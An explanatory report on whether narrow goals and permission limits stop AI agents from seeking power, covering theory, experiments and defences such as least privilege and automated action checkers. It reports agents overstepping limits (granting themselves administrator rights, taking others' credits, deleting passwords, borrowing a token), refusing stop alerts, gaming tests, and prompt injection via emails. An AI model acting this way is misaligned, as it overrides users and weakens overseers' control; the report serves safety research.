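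Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi has a very narrow goal, but it would still have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more digits.

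### A website and a set of administrator rights

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to keep its website fast. With its present access, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. With administrator rights, which would let it change anything on the firm's servers, it would succeed 99% of the time. An agent that maximises its chance of success will take those rights if doing so has no downside.

Narrowing the goal doesn't change this. Even if the firm asked only for a fast home page on weekdays, the agent would still take the rights as long as they made that more likely. A broader goal would give the agent more uses for the rights, but a single use is enough reason to take them.

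The firm could instead subtract a penalty *c* from the agent's score for taking the rights. The agent then takes them if

0.99 − *c* > 0.90,

so the penalty stops it only if *c* is above 0.09. To set the penalty, the firm has to know roughly how much the rights are worth to the agent, and that can change. If a surge of visitors cuts the chance of success to 60% without the rights and 95% with them, a penalty of 0.10 that worked the day before no longer does. A huge penalty would work every time, but it amounts to a ban. Either way, the firm has to list what it is penalising, and an agent might borrow a colleague's login instead, much as Claude Opus 4.6 used someone else's access token.

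The firm could also tell the agent to stop at "good enough", say an 85% chance of success. Plans with and without administrator rights can both meet that threshold, so the instruction permits either. The choice then depends on something else, such as which plan the agent thinks of first. If the agent picks at random among acceptable plans, and eight of the ten use administrator rights, it will take those rights 80% of the time. A 95% threshold would be worse, because only plans that use the rights would meet it.

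The example assumes that more access helps and has no drawbacks. Theorists disagree about how often this is true of real goals and situations.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the argument its best-known mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a finite set of states, with an agent that moves between them and collects a reward in each. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which lists the reward for every state. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. They ask which moves are optimal for most reward functions, rather than what one agent would do.

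This graph simplifies their main example:

```
              start
          /     |     \
   shutdown   left    right
       |        |     /   \
       A        B    C     D
```

The agent moves once from the start and stays where it ends up, either in A, where it is switched off for good, or in B, C or D. It is patient, so only the reward in the final state matters. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. The best final state is on the right in 12 of these arrangements, on the left in six, and shutdown in six. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements because shutdown is only one of the four final states, although nothing in the model penalizes being switched off.

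The general theorem applies when one of two branches contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards make the larger branch best as make the smaller one best. The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose going left leads to B, and going right leads to C or D. If going left is best because B has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of B and C makes going right best. Each arrangement that makes left best can therefore be paired with a different one that makes right best, and going right is also best whenever D has the highest reward.

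Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could get across many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent in a room where it can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. By this measure, an agent has more power when it keeps its options open.

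The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe, and that the branches match closely enough for one to contain a copy of the other. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They present their more alarming claim, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, only as a conjecture.

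A narrow goal is just one reward function, and the theorem has no exception for it. But the theorem doesn't prove that any particular narrow goal favours more access, so the firm with the website would still have to work out what its own instruction rewards.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad object that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources, because doing so would delay the milk. In the website example, obtaining the rights might take a week of paperwork, so an agent trying to fix a slow site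 might reasonably decide not to seek them.

Gallow then tests the idea in a model where the agent's desires are chosen at random. Rational agents in this model lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. The bias towards having more choices later resembles the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow stresses that this is different from having more power in the ordinary sense. Administrator rights give an agent both more choices and more power.

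*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mainly addresses a much stronger claim, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. People often want money but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an agent that finds power useful need not do whatever it takes to get it.

Thorstad makes three objections to the use of the theorem. First, a tendency to avoid shutdown explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous to begin with. Second, a designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If ten such states replaced A in the graph above, the graph would have 13 final states, and 10/13 of the arrangements, or about 77%, would send the agent to Dreamland.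 Either designers can make agents safe with this trick, or an intelligent agent would treat all those states as roughly equivalent, in which case we can learn little about what it will do by counting states.

The third objection, that training does not shuffle rewards at random, is the most serious for predictions about real systems. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and it would be odd to say these values could easily have been reversed just because a mathematician can swap the rewards assigned to the two acts. If training reliably teaches an agent to respect its limits, it doesn't matter how many other reward functions would have favoured breaking them.

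The objections are much less reassuring for the firm with the website. It isn't worried about the end of humanity, and its agent could take administrator rights for an ordinary reason. Thorstad would probably reply that a trained language model brings more to the task than its assigned goal, including a good understanding of what people find acceptable. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, models often continued attacks that they described as out of scope when asked.

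In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Experiments are a better guide to how more ordinary agents will behave.

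### What trained models do

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), the closest experiment to the website example, put seven language models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 routine tasks, such as creating a user account that could only read log files. An agent counted as seeking power if it went beyond what the task needed, for example by giving itself unlimited rights. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rate ranged from zero to about 5.6%, depending on the model.

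Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because of confusion. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions. Agents sought power more often on harder tasks, in 8.7% of those that took them 16 to 20 turns compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Warning the models that they would be terminated for poor results did not raise the average rate.

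Azarm and colleagues also sent the agents a security alert that told them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, although the alerts contained the correct code. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus 4.6 usually said that an attacker must have sent the alert. That suspicion was not unreasonable, since the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, but the refusals would still be a problem for a firm that needed to stop an agent quickly.

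Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether usefulness drives such behaviour. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud computing credits, and the agent could either cut back services and ask for more money or take another team's credits without permission. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one.

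The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Approved method no longer works | Up 15.7 percentage points |
| Shortcut permitted | Up 6.2 points |
| Rules made vague | Up 4.8 points |
| Task described as critical | No change |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Down 7.6 points |

The last comparison supports the central idea of instrumental convergence, because the models almost stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it was no longer useful. The first shows that taking shortcuts depends heavily on whether the agent can succeed with the access it has. In most cases the researchers could analyse, the agent tried the approved method before taking the shortcut. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the number of shortcuts fell from 13 in 18 runs to four when the models had an approved way to report that they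 were stuck.

Both experiments suggest that models seldom seek extra access by default, but do so more often when the task is hard or the approved route fails. The experiments used simulated tasks and models that have since been replaced. Rates also vary so much between models that neither 5% figure is a good forecast for the next model.

Training could also change these tendencies, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, from training that included problems with checkable answers. They counted answers that showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% after the model had learned to imitate example answers and 38% after it had then learned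 to favour better answers over worse ones. During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the share peaked early at 46% and fell to 12% by the end.

This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more power-seeking. But the study covered only what the model wrote, not what it did with real tools. The two AI judges disagreed on 45% of the answers at the peak, so the rise and fall are more reliable than the exact figures.

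### Trying less hard

If the danger comes from maximising, one remedy is to make the agent try less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise way to do this, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a baseline of ordinary behaviour, such as what careful people do in the same situation, ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

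Suppose the firm has 1,000 records of how its engineers dealt with a slow website, and sets *q* at 0.1. The agent picks at random from the 100 records with the best predicted results. If engineers had given themselves unauthorised rights in two of the 1,000 cases, the agent would do so 2% of the time if both cases were among the top 100, and less often otherwise. A maximiser would do so every time if that had the best predicted result.

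The same reasoning gives a general bound. A quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the baseline to take any given action, so for any harm that cannot be negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the baseline.

With *q* at 0.1, the agent does at most ten times as much harm on average as the engineers, even if the firm forgot to mention that harm in the goal. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, another of Taylor's theorems is more important. By that theorem, quantilizing is the best way to pursue the goal within such a limit on average harm if the designer knows a safe baseline but nothing about the possible harms.

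The bound is weak when harmful actions are common in the baseline. *When to use quantilization* explains that people may forget to list some failures in the goal, but the method works only if they rarely make those mistakes themselves. If the engineers had used administrator rights in 150 of the 1,000 cases, all of the top 100 might involve those rights, and the agent would then take them every time. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes three steps separately, with *q* at 0.1 each time, could be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as the engineers to carry out a particular harmful plan.

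Researchers have tried quantilizers on simulated tasks and video games, but a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought called training a quantilizer an open problem. Developers already use a related method, which penalises a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. That penalty limits the average change, so it doesn't guarantee that a rare harmful action stays rare.

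### Penalising a change in power

A designer can also penalise side effects directly. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method that doesn't require a list of every bad outcome. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which need not relate to the task, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Gaining administrator rights would make many unrelated goals easier to pursue, so the penalty would be large.

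Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the best total reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let *a*₀ be a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

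The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for the task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale can be the sum of the *Q*ᵢ values after doing nothing.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to copy data, delete files and send emails. After doing nothing, the agent could score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on them, which add up to a scale of 1. With administrator rights it could score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so the penalty is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. If λ is 0.1, taking the rights scores 0.99 − 0.11 = 0.88. Restarting a slow server might change the auxiliary scores by only 0.01 in total, so ordinary work scores about 0.90, and the agent doesn't take the rights.

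This example works only if the agent must take the rights now or never. If it could take them a minute later, doing nothing now would barely reduce what it could achieve on the auxiliary goals, because the calculation assumes that it would then take the rights and pursue those goals as well as possible. The penalty for taking them now would therefore be close to zero. The method depends on the choice of default and on what the agent could do next.

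Overman and Bayati list three other limits of the method: it requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often violations happen. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in simple simulated environments the method avoided side effects even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjust λ as the agent works, which limited violations in tests on coding tasks and text games.

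### Shorter horizons and smaller jobs

Getting extra access often makes an agent perform worse at first and better later. Suppose the website agent needs four hours to obtain administrator rights, and the site is fast only half the time during those hours. Afterwards the site is fast 99% of the time, instead of the 90% the agent would achieve without the rights. The agent makes up the lost time about 22 hours after it starts. It therefore does better without the rights if the firm scores it over an eight-hour shift, but better with them if the firm scores it over a month.

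Short-horizon training tries to produce agents that care only about the near future. In the extreme case of Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that considers only its next reward has no general reason to prefer a room with more options, because it gives no weight to what it could do there later.

*MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested a form of short-horizon training on language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The paper's method instead rewarded each step separately, using an overseer's judgement of whether the tests were good, and the model did not learn to do this. However, the method limits the agent's long-term planning to being only about as good as the overseer's.

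A short horizon also doesn't stop an agent from acquiring access it can use right away. The agent on the eight-hour shift would acquire the rights if doing so took one minute. The horizon also has to be short in practice, and agents can extend it by leaving accounts or passwords for later agents. Training a model on short tasks doesn't guarantee that it will be short-sighted, because it may learn a more general habit of preparing for the future.

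Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could get most of what they want from advanced AI by dividing the work among many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. One service might find the cause of a slow web page, another might propose a repair, and a third might test it, while an engineer decides whether to install it. None would have the continuing goal of keeping the website fast, so none would gain from holding administrator rights overnight.

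The proposal works only if people can divide the job and trust the coordinator. If the firm hands the coordination to an AI agent with an open-ended goal, that agent faces the original choice about the rights, but can now use many capable services. Firms also have a commercial reason to resist the idea, because every decision left to an engineer takes time and money. Bounded services are hard to test in one experiment because they are a way of organising work rather than an algorithm. Ordinary software such as a translation program shows that a useful service can work this way, but not that a set of services could replace an agent on a long and unpredictable job.

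### Which kinds of narrowness matter?

A goal can be narrow in subject, in duration, in the effort it calls for, or in the side effects it allows. Legislators usually gave central banks goals that were narrow in subject, which on its own does the least to limit control. A narrow subject mainly helps the overseer notice requests unrelated to the goal. If a website agent asks for the payroll records, an engineer can see at once that something is wrong, but a request for administrator rights on the web server looks like part of the job. Garicano's complaint about the ECB is similar, since almost anything that affects the economy can look relevant to price stability.

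A limit on duration helps most when new access is slow to obtain and the agent can't pass it on. A limit on effort helps if it keeps the agent close to behaviour that is already safe, as a quantilizer does, but a "good enough" threshold leaves the agent free to choose how to reach it. With either limit, the firm must also make sure the agent can do its job with the access it has. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the largest rise in shortcuts when the approved method stopped working, so an impossible narrow task may be riskier than a broader one that the agent can finish.

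Only a limit on side effects directly addresses what the agent comes to control. It is also the hardest limit to write, because somebody has to decide which changes count and what would have happened without the agent. For the website, "keep the site fast and end each day with no more access than you started with" would restrict the agent far more than any narrower definition of "fast". The firm would still need to check the agent's access without relying on the agent's own reports.

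## What do limits on tools and permissions add?

The firm with the slow website could leave its AI agent's goal unchanged and refuse the agent administrator rights. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, in a 1975 paper on computer security. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their statement that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted programs to have no access until somebody grants it.

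Coding agents usually start with broad access. Once installed, they can typically read the developer's files, use stored passwords and reach the internet. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies also tend to start by giving their agents every credential the role might ever require.

Ordinary software can enforce a limit on access without judging what the agent is trying to achieve. As Noyan argues, an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. But the agent may find one elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a borrowed access token.

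### Six ways to narrow access

| Limit | What it could mean for the website agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The agent can read speed reports and restart servers, but has no command line | Misuse of the tools on the list |
| Rules on how to use a tool | It can restart only the web servers | Restarting them at a bad moment |
| Credential for one task | Its password works only for this repair | Anything the password allows during the repair |
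| Expiry date | Its access ends at 6 p.m. | Anything it does before then |
| Spending cap | It can spend up to £50 a day on extra servers | £50 a day badly spent |
| Approval for risky steps | An engineer must agree before it deletes anything | Careless approval |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common software for building agents and found that it controls which tools a model can see but does not, by default, check each use of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on its task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test cannot also change the system that publishes the software. It also recommends that agents get a short-lived credential for each operation instead of holding lasting secrets.

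Leaving the choice of tools to the agent works less well. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave models several simulated tools, each of which could finish the task alone. Many models picked a more powerful tool than they needed, or switched to one after a weaker tool briefly failed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) found that 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful option than necessary in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

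### Progent and MiniScope

Software can also work out the limits for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Ordinary software then blocks any action that no rule allows.

Suppose a user tells an agent to do the jobs listed in an email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. If the jobs include a summary of recent messages on the chat service Slack, the model proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack. A mathematical check determines whether each change narrows or widens what the agent may do. Narrower rules take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. For example, once the agent learns the user's Slack name, a narrower rule lets it post only to that name.

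Shi and colleagues tested Progent against hidden instructions that attackers plant in emails and web pages. On a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another set, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user, so these results relied mainly on the model writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the rules for the first set, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened the rules, so a reviewer would have few to check.

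A system that blocks everything outside the task should also stop an agent that oversteps when no attacker is involved, but Shi and colleagues did not measure this.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that services such as Gmail and Dropbox already offer. It compares what each permission allows, then calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. The agent starts with no access, and the user can grant each permission once or permanently. When the researchers had leading 2025 models choose the permissions instead, the models found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time.

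MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agents completed with and without MiniScope, so the amount of work lost is unknown.

They also applied their method to products already on the market. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra functions included changing and deleting emails, although the connection was offered only for reading them. But even the smallest permission can be broad. Permission to send Slack messages usually lets an agent write to anyone in the company, and MiniScope does not restrict what an agent does within a permission the user has granted.

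### Permissions that outlast their use

An agent may keep a permission long after it stops needing it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "privilege creep" in *CreepScope* and propose measuring it by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent has but does not need at that moment.

A task might have three steps, each needing its own permission: reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message. If an agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of 6 across the task. If it receives each permission when it first needs it but never gives one back, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it receives each permission when needed and loses it after that step, the total is zero.

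Across 12 longer tasks, the three methods had average totals of 26, 13 and 0, respectively, compared with 117 for an agent with full access. The first two methods left the same amount of access in place after its last use, so granting permissions later removed only the access that came too early. A firm that grants access only on request therefore still has to revoke it after its last use.

Yu and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated email task in which a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The agent sent the message in all nine runs when it still had permission to send, and in none of the three when that permission had expired. It finished its real task every time. But the researchers had specified in advance which permissions each step needed. A real system would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction would stop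 the agent partway through its task.

### Four coding products, two conflicting results

The experiments most relevant to narrow goals and narrow instruments gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did something nobody had authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, a test with 500 such tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the paper's illustration, three of four products deleted the passwords.

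The researchers ran the same models inside different products, which are the software that supplies a model's tools and controls when it stops to ask the user. In Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which ran permissively, agents overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs. In OpenHands, an open platform that asks before continuing, they overstepped in 0.2–4.5%. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands.

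Asking did not seem to reduce task completion much. Agents in OpenHands completed about 75% of their tasks, compared with 70–74% in the other products, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues tested the effect of writing down the user's limits. They prepared two versions of each of 76 hand-picked tasks, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. Inside Claude Code, the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when given the statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Two other models each overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the statement, and in 21.1% and 15.8% without it.

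Qu and colleagues think such statements make overreach harder to measure. Test designers like to spell out the limits so that they can mark the agent fairly, but then the agent only has to match its actions to the text. Real users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to infer it, and a test that includes the list will make agents look safer than they are. The same result gives firms a reason to write the limits down, since agents are more likely to stay within limits that are stated.

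The benefit is less certain than the jump from 0% to 17.1% suggests. Another result without the statement fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when the researchers repeated the runs. Across the full set of 500 tasks, which also varied in wording, difficulty and other features, an explicit limit lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed up in *SNARE* with 10,000 runs of the same four products, using five models. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the runs, and some combinations of product and model overstepped more than others. The choice of product explained 56% of that variation between combinations, the choice of model 21%, and the interaction between the two the remaining 23%. This does not mean that the products caused 56% of the overreach.

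| Product | OverEager-Gen: range across three models | SNARE: average across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

OpenHands had the best result in OverEager-Gen and the worst in SNARE, mostly because SNARE counted differently. OverEager-Gen looked for particular forbidden actions, whereas SNARE also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. A leftover temporary file therefore counted the same as a deleted backup. SNARE also favoured the tasks that most often caused trouble, and it added pressure, such as a note that a demonstration would start in five minutes. Its 19.5% figure shows how often researchers could provoke overreach, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

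Both studies found that the software around a model mattered more than the model. This supports limiting an agent's tools and permissions as well as choosing a well-behaved model, but neither study isolates the effect of permissions, because the products also differ in their instructions and tools. The result for OpenHands reversed in the later study, so it is hard to attribute its low rate in the earlier one to asking alone.

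### Approval by habit

Requiring approval protects a firm only if somebody considers the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

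The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the drop during long sessions suggests that repeated requests wear people down.

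Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably rejected a plan because they wanted different work done, not because they were worried about safety. Even so, a firm may get more scrutiny by asking for approval of one whole plan than by asking for approval of fifty separate commands.

### Written rules on what counts as permission

Anthropic's alternative, which became the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026, is a second model that checks risky actions against written rules. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the user's request determines what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses to do on its own needs the user's agreement, even if it serves the user's goal. If a user asks the agent to tidy up some old versions of the code, the agent may not delete a whole batch of them. It also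 may not treat the question "Can we fix this?" as an instruction.

More than twenty other default rules block actions such as turning off logs, searching for usable passwords and changing the agent's own permissions. When the checker blocks an action, it sends the agent an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

Joseph Gold drew a similar line for the IMF when he denied that having a purpose gave it jurisdiction. The checker also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's reasoning, so a clever argument that an action serves the goal cannot affect its decision. This matters because researchers found convenient reasoning in Mythos 5.

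In an early test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped at Anthropic, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly classed the action as dangerous but had wrongly taken something the user said as permission. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the later study with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Written rules can thus work better than tired people, but the checker still has to interpret vague instructions.

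### Where access limits fall short

Limiting an agent's tools barely restricts it if one of those tools can do almost anything. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let any program written in Python or another common language run, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. The company's automatic checker now ignores such broad rules.

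General-purpose tools are also harder to restrict in detail. Progent can limit an email tool to one recipient because the recipient is a separate field in each request. A command line accepts whole programs, so whoever writes the rule would have to predict what each program will do. The firm could replace the command line with a few narrow tools, such as one that restarts the web server, but then the agent could not make repairs that nobody had foreseen.

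Tools that are harmless alone can be powerful together. Suppose one agent can read salary records, another can publish pages on the firm's website, and both can use the same shared folder. Together they can publish salaries, which neither could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore examines how permissions combine across all of a firm's agents. Noyan proposes banning dangerous combinations, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

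*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases in which "least privilege" can be ambiguous because there may be no single smallest set of permissions. An agent that has to read one report might do so with access to everything in the finance folder or to every file changed today. Each option exposes files that the other does not, so somebody has to decide which files matter more.

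Developers have little reason to make that effort. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) described the problem before AI agents existed. Software that asks for more access can do more, and users can hardly tell when a developer has asked for too much. If every developer asks for everything, the permission system becomes irrelevant. Limits that are too tight also cause trouble. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents take more unauthorised shortcuts when the approved method stops working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of authorisation systems should count wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

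### Limits on what agents can spend

All of these limits depend on the firm that runs the agent, but payment networks could impose others from outside. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views, Denton suggests requiring firms to register the payment accounts that agents control. Regulators could then restrict what the accounts are used for, cap spending, investigate unusual payments and cut off an agent in an emergency.

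Payments are a suitable place to limit AI agents because most of them pass through a few large networks that can monitor and block them. These limits would also be easy to relax if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

Denton gives the example of a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A $20 cap would have prevented this, but a rule limiting the agent to groceries would not. Agents might get around spending limits by using cryptocurrency, although Denton argues that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system. Spending limits also would not prevent overreach that costs no money, such as the Replit database deletion or Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project.

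Denton suggests that a central bank's remit could include the emergency controls where financial stability is at risk. This would be mission push if Parliament gave the Bank of England the job, but critics could fairly call it mission creep if the Bank inferred the job from its existing duty to protect financial stability.

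## Which lessons from agencies carry over to AI agents?

Several writers have suggested that people who build or use AI agents could borrow from the design of public agencies. Delegation Risk Framework's *Case Studies*, part of an online guide to the risks of handing work to people or software, makes the most direct comparison. It describes central banks as very powerful but with little freedom in how they use that power, which it attributes to a goal set from outside, decisions by committee, openness, limited terms of office and legal limits. An AI system could have the same features, with several models deciding together and retraining or checks serving as regular "reappointment".

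The idea is that a central bank's structural limits should work whether or not its officials care about stable prices. Such limits are attractive for AI agents because their motives are hard to verify. But the guide offers no data for its scores, such as 85 out of 100 for a central bank's power. It also notes that central banks can reinterpret their mandates, which is what the ECB's critics complain about. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* concedes that its methods are "largely untested at scale" for AI.

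*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which Congress and the courts use to control agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Judges who cannot assess a technical decision can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not justifications it thought of later. Caputo proposes similar rules for AI systems that help govern AI, for example by setting risk thresholds, but calls the analysis preliminary.

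In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) starts from the law on people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. This law allows for gaps in instructions. Someone who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has not said which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. A human given that instruction must interpret it as the person who gave it would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

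### An artificial central banker

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues have studied what could happen when a central bank hands its own work to AI. Their VoxEU article *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* describes a hypothetical "Bank of England Bot", or BoB, that starts with simple jobs and gradually gets harder ones.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, use six criteria to judge whether a regulatory task suits AI, including how much data exists, how clear the objective is and how much harm a mistake would do. Detecting fraud suits AI because examples are plentiful, the rules rarely change and most mistakes are small. Dealing with a global financial crisis suits it poorly on all six criteria. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and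 each crisis is different.

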